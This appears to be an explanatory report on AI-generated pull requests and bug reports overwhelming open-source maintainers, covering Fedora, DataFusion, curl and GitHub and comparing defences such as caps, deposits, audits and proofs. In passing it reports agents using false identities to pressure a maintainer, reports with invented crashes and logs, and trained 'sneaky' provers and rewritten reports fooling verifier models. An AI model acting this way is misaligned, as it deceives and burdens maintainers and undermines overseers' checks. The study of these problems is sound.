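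In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. This tactic did not depend on using up the maintainer's time.

The Fedora case is the only one in which the main problem was the effort of answering the agent. The agent seems to have been polite throughout, so a rule against abusive behaviour would not have helped the maintainer.

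### What Fedora changed

Fedora removed the account's group privileges, according to LWN, and Williamson said he would report the two GitHub accounts and the KDE one. Before the agent's owner denied running it, Williamson had also proposed that the agent not assign bugs or change their status, and that a person who understood the subject review any confident claim before the agent posted it.

The main policy change made two-factor authentication (2FA) compulsory for "provenpackagers", a group of trusted developers with unusually broad access to Fedora's packages. 2FA requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. gotmax23 proposed the rule in *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers*. Of the group's 114 members, 59 had not set up the one-time codes. Fedora's engineering committee approved the rule on 23 June by seven votes to none. In *Two-factor authentication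 required for provenpackager members*, Maxwell (2026) gave existing members until 24 September to comply or lose their place in the group until they did.

LWN's second article, *Fedora*, links the rule to the alleged theft of the account, but the idea was older. After the XZ affair, Fedora recommended 2FA to this group but did not require it. Its draft rule for all packagers, *Two-Factor Authentication Requirement for Packagers* (2026), dates from 14 April, six weeks before Williamson discovered the agent. The incident probably sped up a decision that people already wanted.

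Extending the rule to all 1,376 packagers is harder. The day after the vote, decathorpe (2026) opened a discussion titled *Upcoming Change Proposal for making 2FA mandatory for all packagers*. Two participants said they could not support the extension while long-known problems with Fedora's login system remained.

The new rule might not have stopped this agent. Fabio Valentini noted on the mailing list that the agent had acted on the bug tracker and on GitHub, which use separate accounts from Fedora's own. Another developer pointed out that GitHub has required 2FA since 2023. If the owner was running the agent himself, a stricter login would have made no difference.

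Fedora had approved a policy on AI-assisted contributions in 2025. According to It's FOSS, the policy makes human contributors fully responsible, requires them to be open about using AI, and forbids low-quality, unreviewed generated material. It's FOSS argues that the policy could not apply because the account was stolen. But if the owner ran the agent, the policy did apply and he broke it.

Neither the policy nor the login rule gives a maintainer more time to answer objections. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), an interview sponsored by Red Hat, two Red Hat managers discuss treating "no" as a legitimate answer to a pull request, which needs no new rule. Saying no would have ended the exchange over Anaconda as quickly as merging did, provided the maintainer then stopped replying.

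## Pull requests and bug reports that arrive faster than people can review them

A maintainer can reject one bad pull request in a minute or two, but some projects now receive hundreds. Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes how the project's maintainers tried to cope.

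The queue's length measures only how far reviewing has fallen behind. If the extra 200 requests built up over ten weeks, the maintainers fell behind by an average of just 20 a week and may have been reviewing more than ever. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

Lamb used to feel that every contributor deserved a proper review, because opening a pull request took effort and showed that the author cared about the project. Lamb thinks most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents and were probably sent without careful checking. One account opened 12 in under three hours, which would take six hours to review at half an hour each. Lamb thinks most of the senders mean well, since someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may not realise how much work this creates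 for other people.

Much of the generated code was "correct" but solved the wrong problem, or one that nobody had. Such code can take longer to reject than code that fails its tests, because the reviewer has to know the whole system to see why it is a bad idea. Lamb notes that people write plenty of code like this too.

The project also ran short of machine time. It tests every pull request automatically on GitHub's computers. These tests used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours. This delay could hold up anyone who needed a test result, not just reviewers.

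### What DataFusion changed

Contributors without write access (the right to change the project's code directly) can now have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. The account that opened 12 would have had to choose three, and Lamb finds that such choices help show what contributors care about. But the limit applies to each person, so the queue can still grow as more people arrive, and 200 contributors could have 600 requests open at once.

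The project also asked agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight. Maintainers can't see whether anyone supervised an agent, and an agent may never read the policy. The rule probably helps mainly by giving maintainers a reason to close a request without a technical review.

Maintainers now close a request much sooner if it is unlikely to get a review. A script labels "prolific authors" who are probably putting little effort into each request. If one of these authors leaves review comments unanswered, or replies with clearly unedited agent output, the maintainers close the request. A rule like this might have ended the exchange that led to the Fedora merge.

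DataFusion moved the automated tests to contributors' own copies of the project, where they use the contributors' allowance of computing time. Tests on the main project then took minutes again. Lamb gives a clear before-and-after comparison only for this change.

Lamb also began asking for changes much more often, even on pull requests that another maintainer had already approved. One proposal started with more than 1,200 changed lines whose effect was hard to verify. After several revisions, the project merged a 191-line version that clearly showed what had changed. On another proposal, Lamb asked its author over several rounds to read the generated comments and put them in their own words, which cut the added lines only from 1,526 to 1,164.

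Each of those rounds also took some of Lamb's time, so this approach makes sense only for changes the maintainers want. They did not want a series of patches that each handled one more kind of query, because each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results. They stopped accepting these patches and started work on a general solution.

The queue was still growing on 1 December, and Lamb did not expect that to change. It might have grown faster without the new rules, but Lamb does not say how many requests each rule stopped.

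### How common the problem is

Maintainers often call this kind of contribution "AI slop", meaning low-quality work that people generate quickly and in large amounts. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, well-established GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. They removed 173 false matches by hand, leaving 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to the end of July 2026. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level.

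Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any. Two of them, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python tool Click, had about 42% of the total. Half of the 76 had four or fewer.

From the outside, the flagged requests looked ordinary. Raskin and colleagues compared them with an older study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools:

| | Flagged as slop | Before AI tools |
|---|---|---|
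| Median number of commits (saved sets of changes) | 1 | 1 |
| Median number of files changed | 2 | 2 |
| Average number of comments | 2.3 | about 3 |
| Share merged | 0.6% | 84.7% |

Most of the pull requests were small, with a median of 37 lines added or deleted, so they took up reviewers' time through their number rather than their size. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours.

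The gap in merge rates comes partly from how the researchers chose the sample. Maintainers usually call a request slop when they have decided to refuse it. If they mistook a bad change for a good one and merged it, they would have had no reason to add the label. The 0.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often maintainers merge bad AI-generated code.

The search also missed projects that use other words. DataFusion's "prolific author" label would not have matched, and the project's worst months came after July anyway. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum. But some of the growth may only reflect wider use of the word "slop", and inexperienced people may have written some of the flagged requests.

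The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, a press release from October 2026, puts the share of slop much higher, at 25% of incoming pull requests and 31% in large projects. Of the maintainers surveyed, 59% had seen contributions increase since generative AI arrived.

The 25% figure for slop comes from estimates by 111 of the survey's 234 respondents, not from a count of pull requests (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). The organisers recruited people through newsletters, social media and partners, so those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The two results are compatible, because a maintainer may consider a quarter of the queue worthless without labelling any of it.

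Survey respondents who use AI said it roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts reviewing time by more than 40% (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). If writing takes 48% as long as before and reviewing takes 60%, the ratio of reviewing time to writing time rises by only a quarter. That increase is small compared with what happened at DataFusion, where many senders seem to have skipped most of the work of understanding their own code.

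In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured activity in 294 widely used projects. They forecast 2025 activity from 2023 and 2024 data, then compared the forecast with actual activity. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected, or about 520 extra a week. That is fewer than two extra a week per project, so the average project saw only a small increase. The study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in 2025.

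### GitHub's cap on open pull requests

On 17 June 2026 GitHub began letting any project limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a contributor who reaches the limit has to close a request, or get one merged, before opening another. Requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

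GitHub has published no measurement of the effect. It quotes three projects that like the feature, including AutoGPT, whose maintainer says it has made the team want to review pull requests again. In Raskin and colleagues' data, the number of flagged requests rose slightly, from 327 in June to 335 in July. That is weak evidence either way, because the study did not record which projects had set a limit.

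The same data suggest that a cap would miss most slop. In Click, 256 people opened the 291 flagged requests, so at least 221 of them opened only one flagged request. A limit of three would not have affected them unless they also had other requests open.

Closing requests quickly also weakens a cap on open requests, because each closure lets the sender open another. Flagged requests that maintainers rejected stayed open for 3.25 days on average. At that rate, someone who always had three open could send about 28 a month. If maintainers closed every request after six hours, the same person could send about 360 a month. Projects that close requests quickly may also have to ban people who keep sending bad ones.

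GitHub acknowledges that a limit in one project doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of others. Lamb found several accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 projects in 30 days. GitHub is exploring controls that would work across projects.

### curl's bug bounty

The data-transfer tool curl, which has many billions of installations, used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws in it. In September 2025 its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week, and assessing one could take from hours to several days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2025).

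Afroz and colleagues report that about one in six reports used to be valid, but that this fell to between one in twenty and one in thirty as AI-generated reports arrived. If each report takes four hours to assess, the team used to spend 24 hours per real vulnerability and now spends 80 to 120. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, examines a report about a function that did not exist. The report described a crash that had never happened and included an invented debugging record.

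The senders were probably not trying to exhaust the team, since an unread report earned nothing. But a report with a 5% chance of earning a reward is worth sending if it costs less than 5% of that reward to write, and generating one with AI costs almost nothing.

The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a report-handling platform, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) admits in *curl security moves again* that the move was a mistake. The project made HackerOne its official channel again on 1 March, still without a reward.

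The junk reports then almost disappeared. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, about the same as in 2024. Ending the reward may have helped, but the AI tools were also improving. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Since curl's decision could not have improved reports to Firefox, better tools probably explain much of the change.

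The workload still increased, because so many good reports arrived:

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3–4 a week (September) | about 5% (July) |
| April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| A few days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | not given |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

At seven reports a week and a 15% confirmation rate, the team would receive about one report of a real vulnerability a week and six that weren't vulnerabilities. In 2025 it dismissed only three or four a week. According to Stenberg's slides, better reports also take longer to assess. Willison quotes a May post in which Stenberg says he is working more than ever, so much that his wife has raised concerns about his hours.

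Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues against the advice he often gets to ignore AI-generated reports, because many of them describe real flaws and ignoring a real flaw leaves curl's users exposed. A DataFusion maintainer can leave an unwanted improvement unread with little harm, but an unread security report may describe a flaw that attackers can already use.

The curl team therefore announced that from 26 October it would handle vulnerability reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg concedes that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers more time to exploit minor flaws. According to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), the project also cut the number of pull requests a contributor can have open to two, after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones.

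In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the curl team classified five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, and three as not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Most of the 41 real problems were ones no user had ever run into. The curl team had signed up for the scan, and Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

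### Who gains from a full queue

Flooding a queue rarely gets bad code merged, because someone has to accept each pull request first. Even if every flagged request had the same chance, a sender would need about 160 of them to get one merged. But flooding takes up maintainers' time, and honest contributors get fewer and later reviews. None of these studies measured how much longer honest contributors wait, though the seven-hour test delays and Lamb's decision to stop giving everyone a full review show how flooding harms them.

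Senders may have other reasons to continue. In Reddit threads that Afroz and colleagues analysed, commenters wrote that people use pull requests to make their GitHub profiles look better to employers. One commenter warned that some people were building believable profiles for later attacks. A sender with either motive would still prefer a merge, but can tolerate many failures when each attempt takes only a short prompt.

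Bad code is more likely to be merged when a tired maintainer relies on an agent's review. Lamb says DataFusion's maintainers increasingly approve pull requests apparently just because a coding agent has approved them, and that this has made the code worse. Suppose 25 of every 100 pull requests are bad and the reviewing agent misses one bad request in five. If maintainers accept its verdicts without reading the code, five bad changes are merged. The reviewing agent may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

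Lamb's remedy is to reread approved requests before merging them, which uses up the attention the agent was supposed to save. Lamb does not report how many bad changes got through.

### Maintainers who welcome AI contributions

Some maintainers welcome the extra contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. Early AI fixes were often wrong, but over the past year they have mostly come close to what the library needs. Users who once would only have complained about a bug now send a patch.

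De Icaza also uses AI to review patches. Before reading a patch line by line, he runs it through review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He then decides for himself what to merge. At DataFusion, the agents may be just as good at finding faults, but some maintainers seem to treat an agent's approval as the decision to merge.

De Icaza and Lamb may disagree less than it appears. De Icaza values each pull request as a sign that a user ran into a real problem. But at DataFusion, many pull requests came from people who had probably never used the software, and most of the bugs that AI found in curl were ones no user had encountered. A small library may get pull requests mainly from its own users, while a famous project also gets them from people who want their agents to fix something well known. Large projects reported the most slop in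 the survey, which fits this explanation. De Icaza himself says his approach would be hard to scale up for a few overstretched maintainers.

He objects to rules that ban AI-assisted code regardless of its quality. He sent the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had already used in production and said that he had used AI. The project rejected the fix under its policy. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of Godot. He argues that such bans punish honesty, because contributors who hide their use of AI can still get their code in. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors had disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of the flagged requests.

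### What the filters cost newcomers

In Afroz and colleagues' data, the merge rate for people who contributed to a project only once was 18% below the forecast, or roughly 41% instead of 50%. For people who contributed more than once, it was about 3% below. Worse code could explain this gap, as could maintainers rejecting strangers more readily, and the study's data are consistent with both. Rejection may also increase the number of one-time contributors, because people whose first pull request is rejected are less likely to send another.

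Filters based on a contributor's profile affect beginners much more than a cap of two or three open requests, which hardly affects someone sending a first one. A new GitHub account is one common reason given when an automated check at Transformers flags a request, and the project refused one request by citing a rule against using generative AI for a first contribution. In the whole sample, maintainers gave the author's profile as a reason for 82 requests, and for 117 the only reason they gave was that the work looked AI-generated.

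Contributors protested the flag or closure in only 4.1% of cases. Raskin and colleagues take this as partial reassurance that maintainers did not wrongly accuse many people. But a beginner who gets an unexplained refusal may leave without protesting, and maintainers gave no reason for 439 requests, about a quarter of the total.

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can be hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. It describes Vouch, a system in which people can contribute only after trusted maintainers vouch for them. A newcomer who knows nobody in the project may find getting vouched for harder than writing the code, and a deposit or fee would be another obstacle.

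Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 71% of maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey said AI also makes contributing easier for newcomers. But according to Zorz, more maintainers said newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less. Afroz and colleagues studied the archive of a mailing list for open-source mentors, where one person wrote that patches used to show what had confused a contributor, but generated code hides this.

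Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies they would probably adopt. Of these, 73% chose stricter automated tests, and 71% chose closing suspicious requests without a review. The least popular of the 11 options, at 34%, was bringing in more people to help sort submissions. Afroz and colleagues warn that projects that shut out newcomers to save reviewing time may have fewer maintainers later, because those newcomers would have taken over the reviewing.

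## Defences compared by who pays for the checking

When a project turns newcomers away to save its maintainers' time, the newcomers lose the chance to contribute. Most other defences also shift part of the burden of checking onto other people, who are not always the ones sending the bad work.

| Defence | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Reject whatever takes too long to check | Honest senders whose work is hard to check |
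| Charge for each submission | All senders, especially those who send a lot or have little money |
| Check a random sample and punish bad work | Senders who get caught, and users of the bad work that gets through |
| Require evidence that is quick to check | Senders, who have to produce it |
| Have an AI model read everything first | The evaluator, in computing costs, and anyone the model wrongly rejects |

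Caps on open pull requests belong with the charges, since each request uses up one of a contributor's few places.

### Rejecting whatever takes too long

An evaluator can set the same time limit for checking each submission and reject any that it has not finished checking by then. Making bad work hard to check then does not help an agent get it accepted, and no single submission can use up the whole budget.

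A time limit on each check penalises honest work that is hard to check. Suppose ten good submissions arrive in a week. Seven take half an hour each to check and three take two hours each, so a reviewer with 10 hours could check them all in 9.5. With a limit of one hour per submission, the reviewer finishes the seven and abandons the other three after an hour each. The limit saves three hours but loses three good submissions, which may well be the most valuable, because hard problems often need complicated solutions. Token caps on reasoning models have the same drawback.

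The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, requires a working demonstration of the flaw on its bug bounty form and discards reports without one, without replying. Its security team applies a similar rule to its own AI agents. According to *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026), a suspected bug counts as a finding only if someone who didn't write the demonstration can run it and make the real code fail.

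This rule could make it hard to report bugs that appear only after a series of individually valid steps. Baxevanis considers these the most expensive bugs and finds that single agent sessions are bad at catching them. The team has agents suggest sequences to try, then runs them in separate test software. An outsider who suspects such a bug but has no test software may have nothing to submit.

When time runs out in a match or a debate, the obvious choice for the loser is whoever caused the delay, but that can be hard to establish. When DataFusion's automated tests were taking seven hours, a limit on elapsed time would have penalised contributors for a queue that other people had created. A limit on processor time would have avoided this, but it would have missed GenProg's sleeping programs, which used almost none. A fair test system would need to reserve a machine for each submission and limit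 both elapsed time and processor time. Nobody can measure a human reviewer that way, so an honest sender can't show that the reviewer was slow or kept getting interrupted.

### Paying in computing time

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed in *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* that email senders should have to compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function before using a shared resource. Such schemes are now called *proof of work*.

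The best-known version for email is Hashcash. The sender takes a string containing the recipient's address, the time and a number, and keeps changing the number until a hash function turns the string into an output that starts with enough zeros. Finding an output that starts with 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check it by running the hash function once. Each extra zero doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's. The address and time stop the sender from reusing one solution for many emails.

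In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run and that a serious spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email. If that price returned, a machine would have to send 2,000 emails a day to earn $2, so each puzzle would need to take at least 43 seconds to keep it below that number.

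Spammers also hijack other people's computers. A hijacked machine could solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing, and the owner would pay for the electricity. If spammers controlled a million machines, the puzzles would have to limit each machine to 250 emails a day to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email.

Both limits are well above the average of about 60 legitimate emails per machine per day, but some people send far more than that, and many switch on their computer and send everything at once. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against a day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, allowing for spammers who buy machines up to four times as fast as everyone else's.

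| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers affected, on daily figures | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers affected, on hourly figures | 5% | 13% |

Researchers concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring one only for messages that a filter suspects of being spam. That would spare most honest senders, but the filter has to examine a message before anyone solves a puzzle, and its mistakes would still waste honest people's time.

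Proof of work suits pull requests and bug reports even less, because human attention costs so much more than computing. Suppose an hour of review is worth $50 and a machine costs $1 a day. A puzzle that cost the sender $50 would occupy their computer for 50 days. A one-minute puzzle would hardly bother someone whose agent needs five minutes to write the code. Solving either puzzle is also no evidence that the bug is real or the code is any good.

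### Deposits and fees

It is easier to charge a meaningful price in money. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests a deposit of about $100, with generous refunds for people who are mistaken but sincere. Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, says his company has spent a lot of engineering time on worthless AI-generated reports. At present, the company running a bounty does all the work of checking false reports.

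Suppose a valid report earns a reward *R*, an invalid one loses a deposit *d*, and writing either costs almost nothing. Sending a report pays only if its chance of being valid is above

*d* / (*R* + *d*).

For a reward of $1,000, a $25 deposit makes a report unprofitable on average if its chance of being valid is below 2.4%. A $100 deposit raises that threshold to 9.1%. About 5% of reports to curl were valid in 2025, so a sender with that success rate would still have profited with the $25 deposit but not with the $100 one. A careful researcher who is right half the time would make an average of $450 per report with the larger deposit, instead of $500 with none. The deposit has to grow with the reward, because at a reward of $50,000, a $100 deposit deters only reports with less than a 0.2% chance of being valid.

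Existing schemes differ mainly in who gets the deposit back. Code4rena's *Bounties* requires 25 USDC (a digital token worth about $25) for each report, which the platform keeps if the report is invalid. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* also refunds honest mistakes, so the platform keeps the deposit only when a report is low-effort or abusive. Code4rena's rule is simpler, but it charges a careful researcher who makes a mistake as much as a spammer. Under Cantina's fairer rule, somebody has to read a report closely enough to judge the effort behind it, and the sender may dispute the verdict. Cohen would switch to a plain fee if those disputes took up too much time.

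Fees can also give the evaluator a reason to reject good work. Cohen warns that scammers could announce bounties for fake projects, collect the fees and refuse to pay rewards. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The Ethereum Foundation makes reporters "burn" some cryptocurrency, which destroys it, so nobody profits from a rejection. But burned money doesn't pay for reviewing, and the foundation still warns on its form that a large increase in reports has delayed replies by several days.

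The *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) of the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charges $100 per paper and uses all the proceeds to support reviewers. A paper is free if none of its authors appears on any other submission, so most of the cost falls on people who submit a lot. Academics would find it hard to avoid the fee by using false names, since they want credit for their papers.

There is little evidence so far on how well any of these schemes work. The conference's organisers promised to assess the results, and the two bounty platforms describe their deposits without saying how many bad reports the deposits prevent.

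Some programmes have removed the reward instead, as curl did. Zcash Community Grants stopped paying for reports of flaws in the cryptocurrency Zcash because duplicate and speculative reports were taking engineers away from repairs (*Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, 2026). It still accepts reports. One commenter objected that people who find a flaw and can't get paid for reporting it may exploit it or sell it to a hostile buyer. That risk is greater for a cryptocurrency than for most software, because a flaw may let someone steal money directly.

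### Random audits with a penalty

An evaluator can also accept most work unread, check a random sample and punish anyone whose work turns out to be bad. Suppose bad work gains its sender *V* if nobody audits it and costs the sender *L* if an audit catches it. With a share *q* of submissions audited, the sender's average gain is

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*.

This is negative when *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 1 and *L* is 9, auditing just over 10% of submissions is enough. A reviewer who can check 10 a week could then oversee almost 100. If audits find only half of the bad work they examine, the audit rate has to double to just over 20%.

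The saving depends on the penalty being much larger than the gain:

| Loss when caught, if the gain is 1 | Break-even rate if audits find all bad work | Break-even rate if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | none |
| 0 | 100% | none |

On the internet the penalty is often close to zero, because a sender who gets caught can open a new account. The evaluator would then have to audit nearly everything, which is the work the audits were supposed to save. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this problem on the reporting platform HackerOne, which lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable. This may worry established users, but a newcomer can create another account, and so can a user who has been banned. A deposit helps because each new account would need its own deposit.

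A flood of submissions can defeat audits even when the penalty is large. If the number of submissions doubles from 100 to 200, the same reviewer can audit only 5% of them instead of 10%, and sending bad work becomes profitable again. That may attract more bad work and lower the audit rate further. To prevent this, the evaluator has to delay or refuse submissions that exceed its capacity to audit.

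Audits also deter only people who know about the penalty and care about it. The penalty probably won't deter someone who has told an agent to fix bugs across open-source projects and then stopped monitoring it. With a 10% audit rate, nine tenths of that person's bad work gets in.

The arithmetic is more favourable during training, because developers can choose the penalty and the model can't come back under a new name. Audits would still have to find most kinds of mistakes. If they find only the obvious ones, training will favour the mistakes they miss, much as it favoured programs that passed simple tests in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues.

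### Evidence that is cheap to check

Some evidence takes a lot of work to produce but very little to check. In the programming language Lean, people can state a theorem and write its proof precisely enough for a computer to verify. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so the reviewer never has to read the proof, however long it is. In the debate example, the kernel could check all 1,000 steps of the argument and would reject the proof because of the one false step.

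Someone still has to read the statement that was proved. Suppose an agent proves that its sorting program always produces a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement too, so the reader has to notice that the theorem should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The reader must then check the theorem's definitions and the proof's assumptions, because a false assumption can make anything provable.

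Baxevanis reports that the Ethereum team repeatedly encounters weak statements in its work. Some are true whatever the code does, and others are weaker than the property the team wanted. An agent can write a useless proof of this kind as quickly and confidently as a good one. A sound proof may also cover only a model of the software, which is only assumed to behave like the code people run.

Reading a 20-line theorem is still much less work than reading a 10,000-line proof. The more serious limitation is that many questions reviewers face cannot be stated mathematically. Many of the pull requests that overwhelmed DataFusion contained correct code for problems nobody had, and a proof of correctness would not have made them worth merging.

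For bug reports, the nearest equivalent to a proof is a program that triggers the bug. Running it takes seconds, but it can succeed for the wrong reason. Baxevanis gives two common examples. In the first, the software crashes only in the version developers use for testing, while in the released version a number that grows too large wraps around. In the second, the demonstration builds an internal value by hand that no real input could produce. A reader replying to Cohen complained about AI-written demonstrations that simulate the problem in Python and are hard to follow. The reviewer therefore has to consider whether an attacker could cause the same failure in normal use, which can take much longer than running the program.

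### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. In the main example, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size.

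In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, then trained the prover to play two roles. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier also learned from these solutions, so its training data included the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers. Over the rounds, the prover generally needed more training to find a new trick that worked.

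Human contractors also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. A prover trained only on whether its answers were correct began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text, although its answers were often right. The contractors became slower and less accurate. After the prover trained with the verifier, the contractors judged its helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved more problems than the original model had.

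The prover trained to be easy to check still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the easily checked model and 80% for the other, so the easily checked model gets a quarter fewer correct answers. A user who never checks answers would be better off with the model trained only for correctness.

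The method also depended on knowing the right answers during training and on the verifier's size. Training became unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. These models were much weaker than those in the 2024 experiment, and the single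 model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

With the translator, the developer pays for a second model instead of users having to accept more wrong answers. But Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed only that the text generally became shorter and more structured, so we don't yet know whether people could check it as easily as the solutions in the earlier experiment.

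### AI reviewers as a first filter

AI models can also do some of the checking. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system, calibrated against 3,300 real reports, that assesses each report for about $2 and matches human decisions 85% of the time. Assessing the half-year's reports would cost about $2,800, probably much less than paying engineers to read them.

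A filter's rate of agreement with human reviewers can mislead when most reports are bad. In April 2026, about 15% of the reports to curl described real vulnerabilities. A program that rejected every report would have agreed with curl's team about 85% of the time and missed every vulnerability. To judge a filter, one needs to know both how many good reports it rejects and how many bad ones it passes. The data company Splunk similarly says that claims of "99% confidence" mean little without a defined set of cases, known answers and measured errors.

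Baxevanis describes an Anthropic agent that produced about a thousand reports of possible bugs in Python software. The reports were ranked, and expert review confirmed about 86% of the top group as valid. That figure measures how reliable the top group was but doesn't count the real bugs among the rest. Results also vary with the test. Claude Code's auto mode missed between 5.7% and 81.0% of dangerous actions, depending on the test used.

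Even with a good filter, people have more to read as more reports arrive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are real, and the filter passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. People then have to read 90 real reports and 180 bad ones, or 270 instead of 1,000. If the number of bad reports grows fivefold, they have to read 990, almost as many as the original 1,000. The 10 real reports that the filter rejected remain unread unless somebody checks its rejections.

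A sender with access to a similar model can also rewrite a report until that model accepts it, and then submit it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a judge model's verdicts became much less reliable once another model had trained against them. The filter also costs money to run. At $2 each, assessing 100,000 reports would cost $200,000, and a report containing a planted puzzle could cost more than the average.

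Because of AI agents, the Ethereum Foundation's security team has moved from searching for bugs to judging what the agents find. According to Baxevanis, the team now spends its time building reliable tests, maintaining a list of known issues and handling disclosure, and a person still decides which findings are real. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped paying for reports of flaws in its open-source software because its human reviewers could not keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). This happened even though Google develops some of the strongest AI models and so had more resources than most organisations to automate the work.
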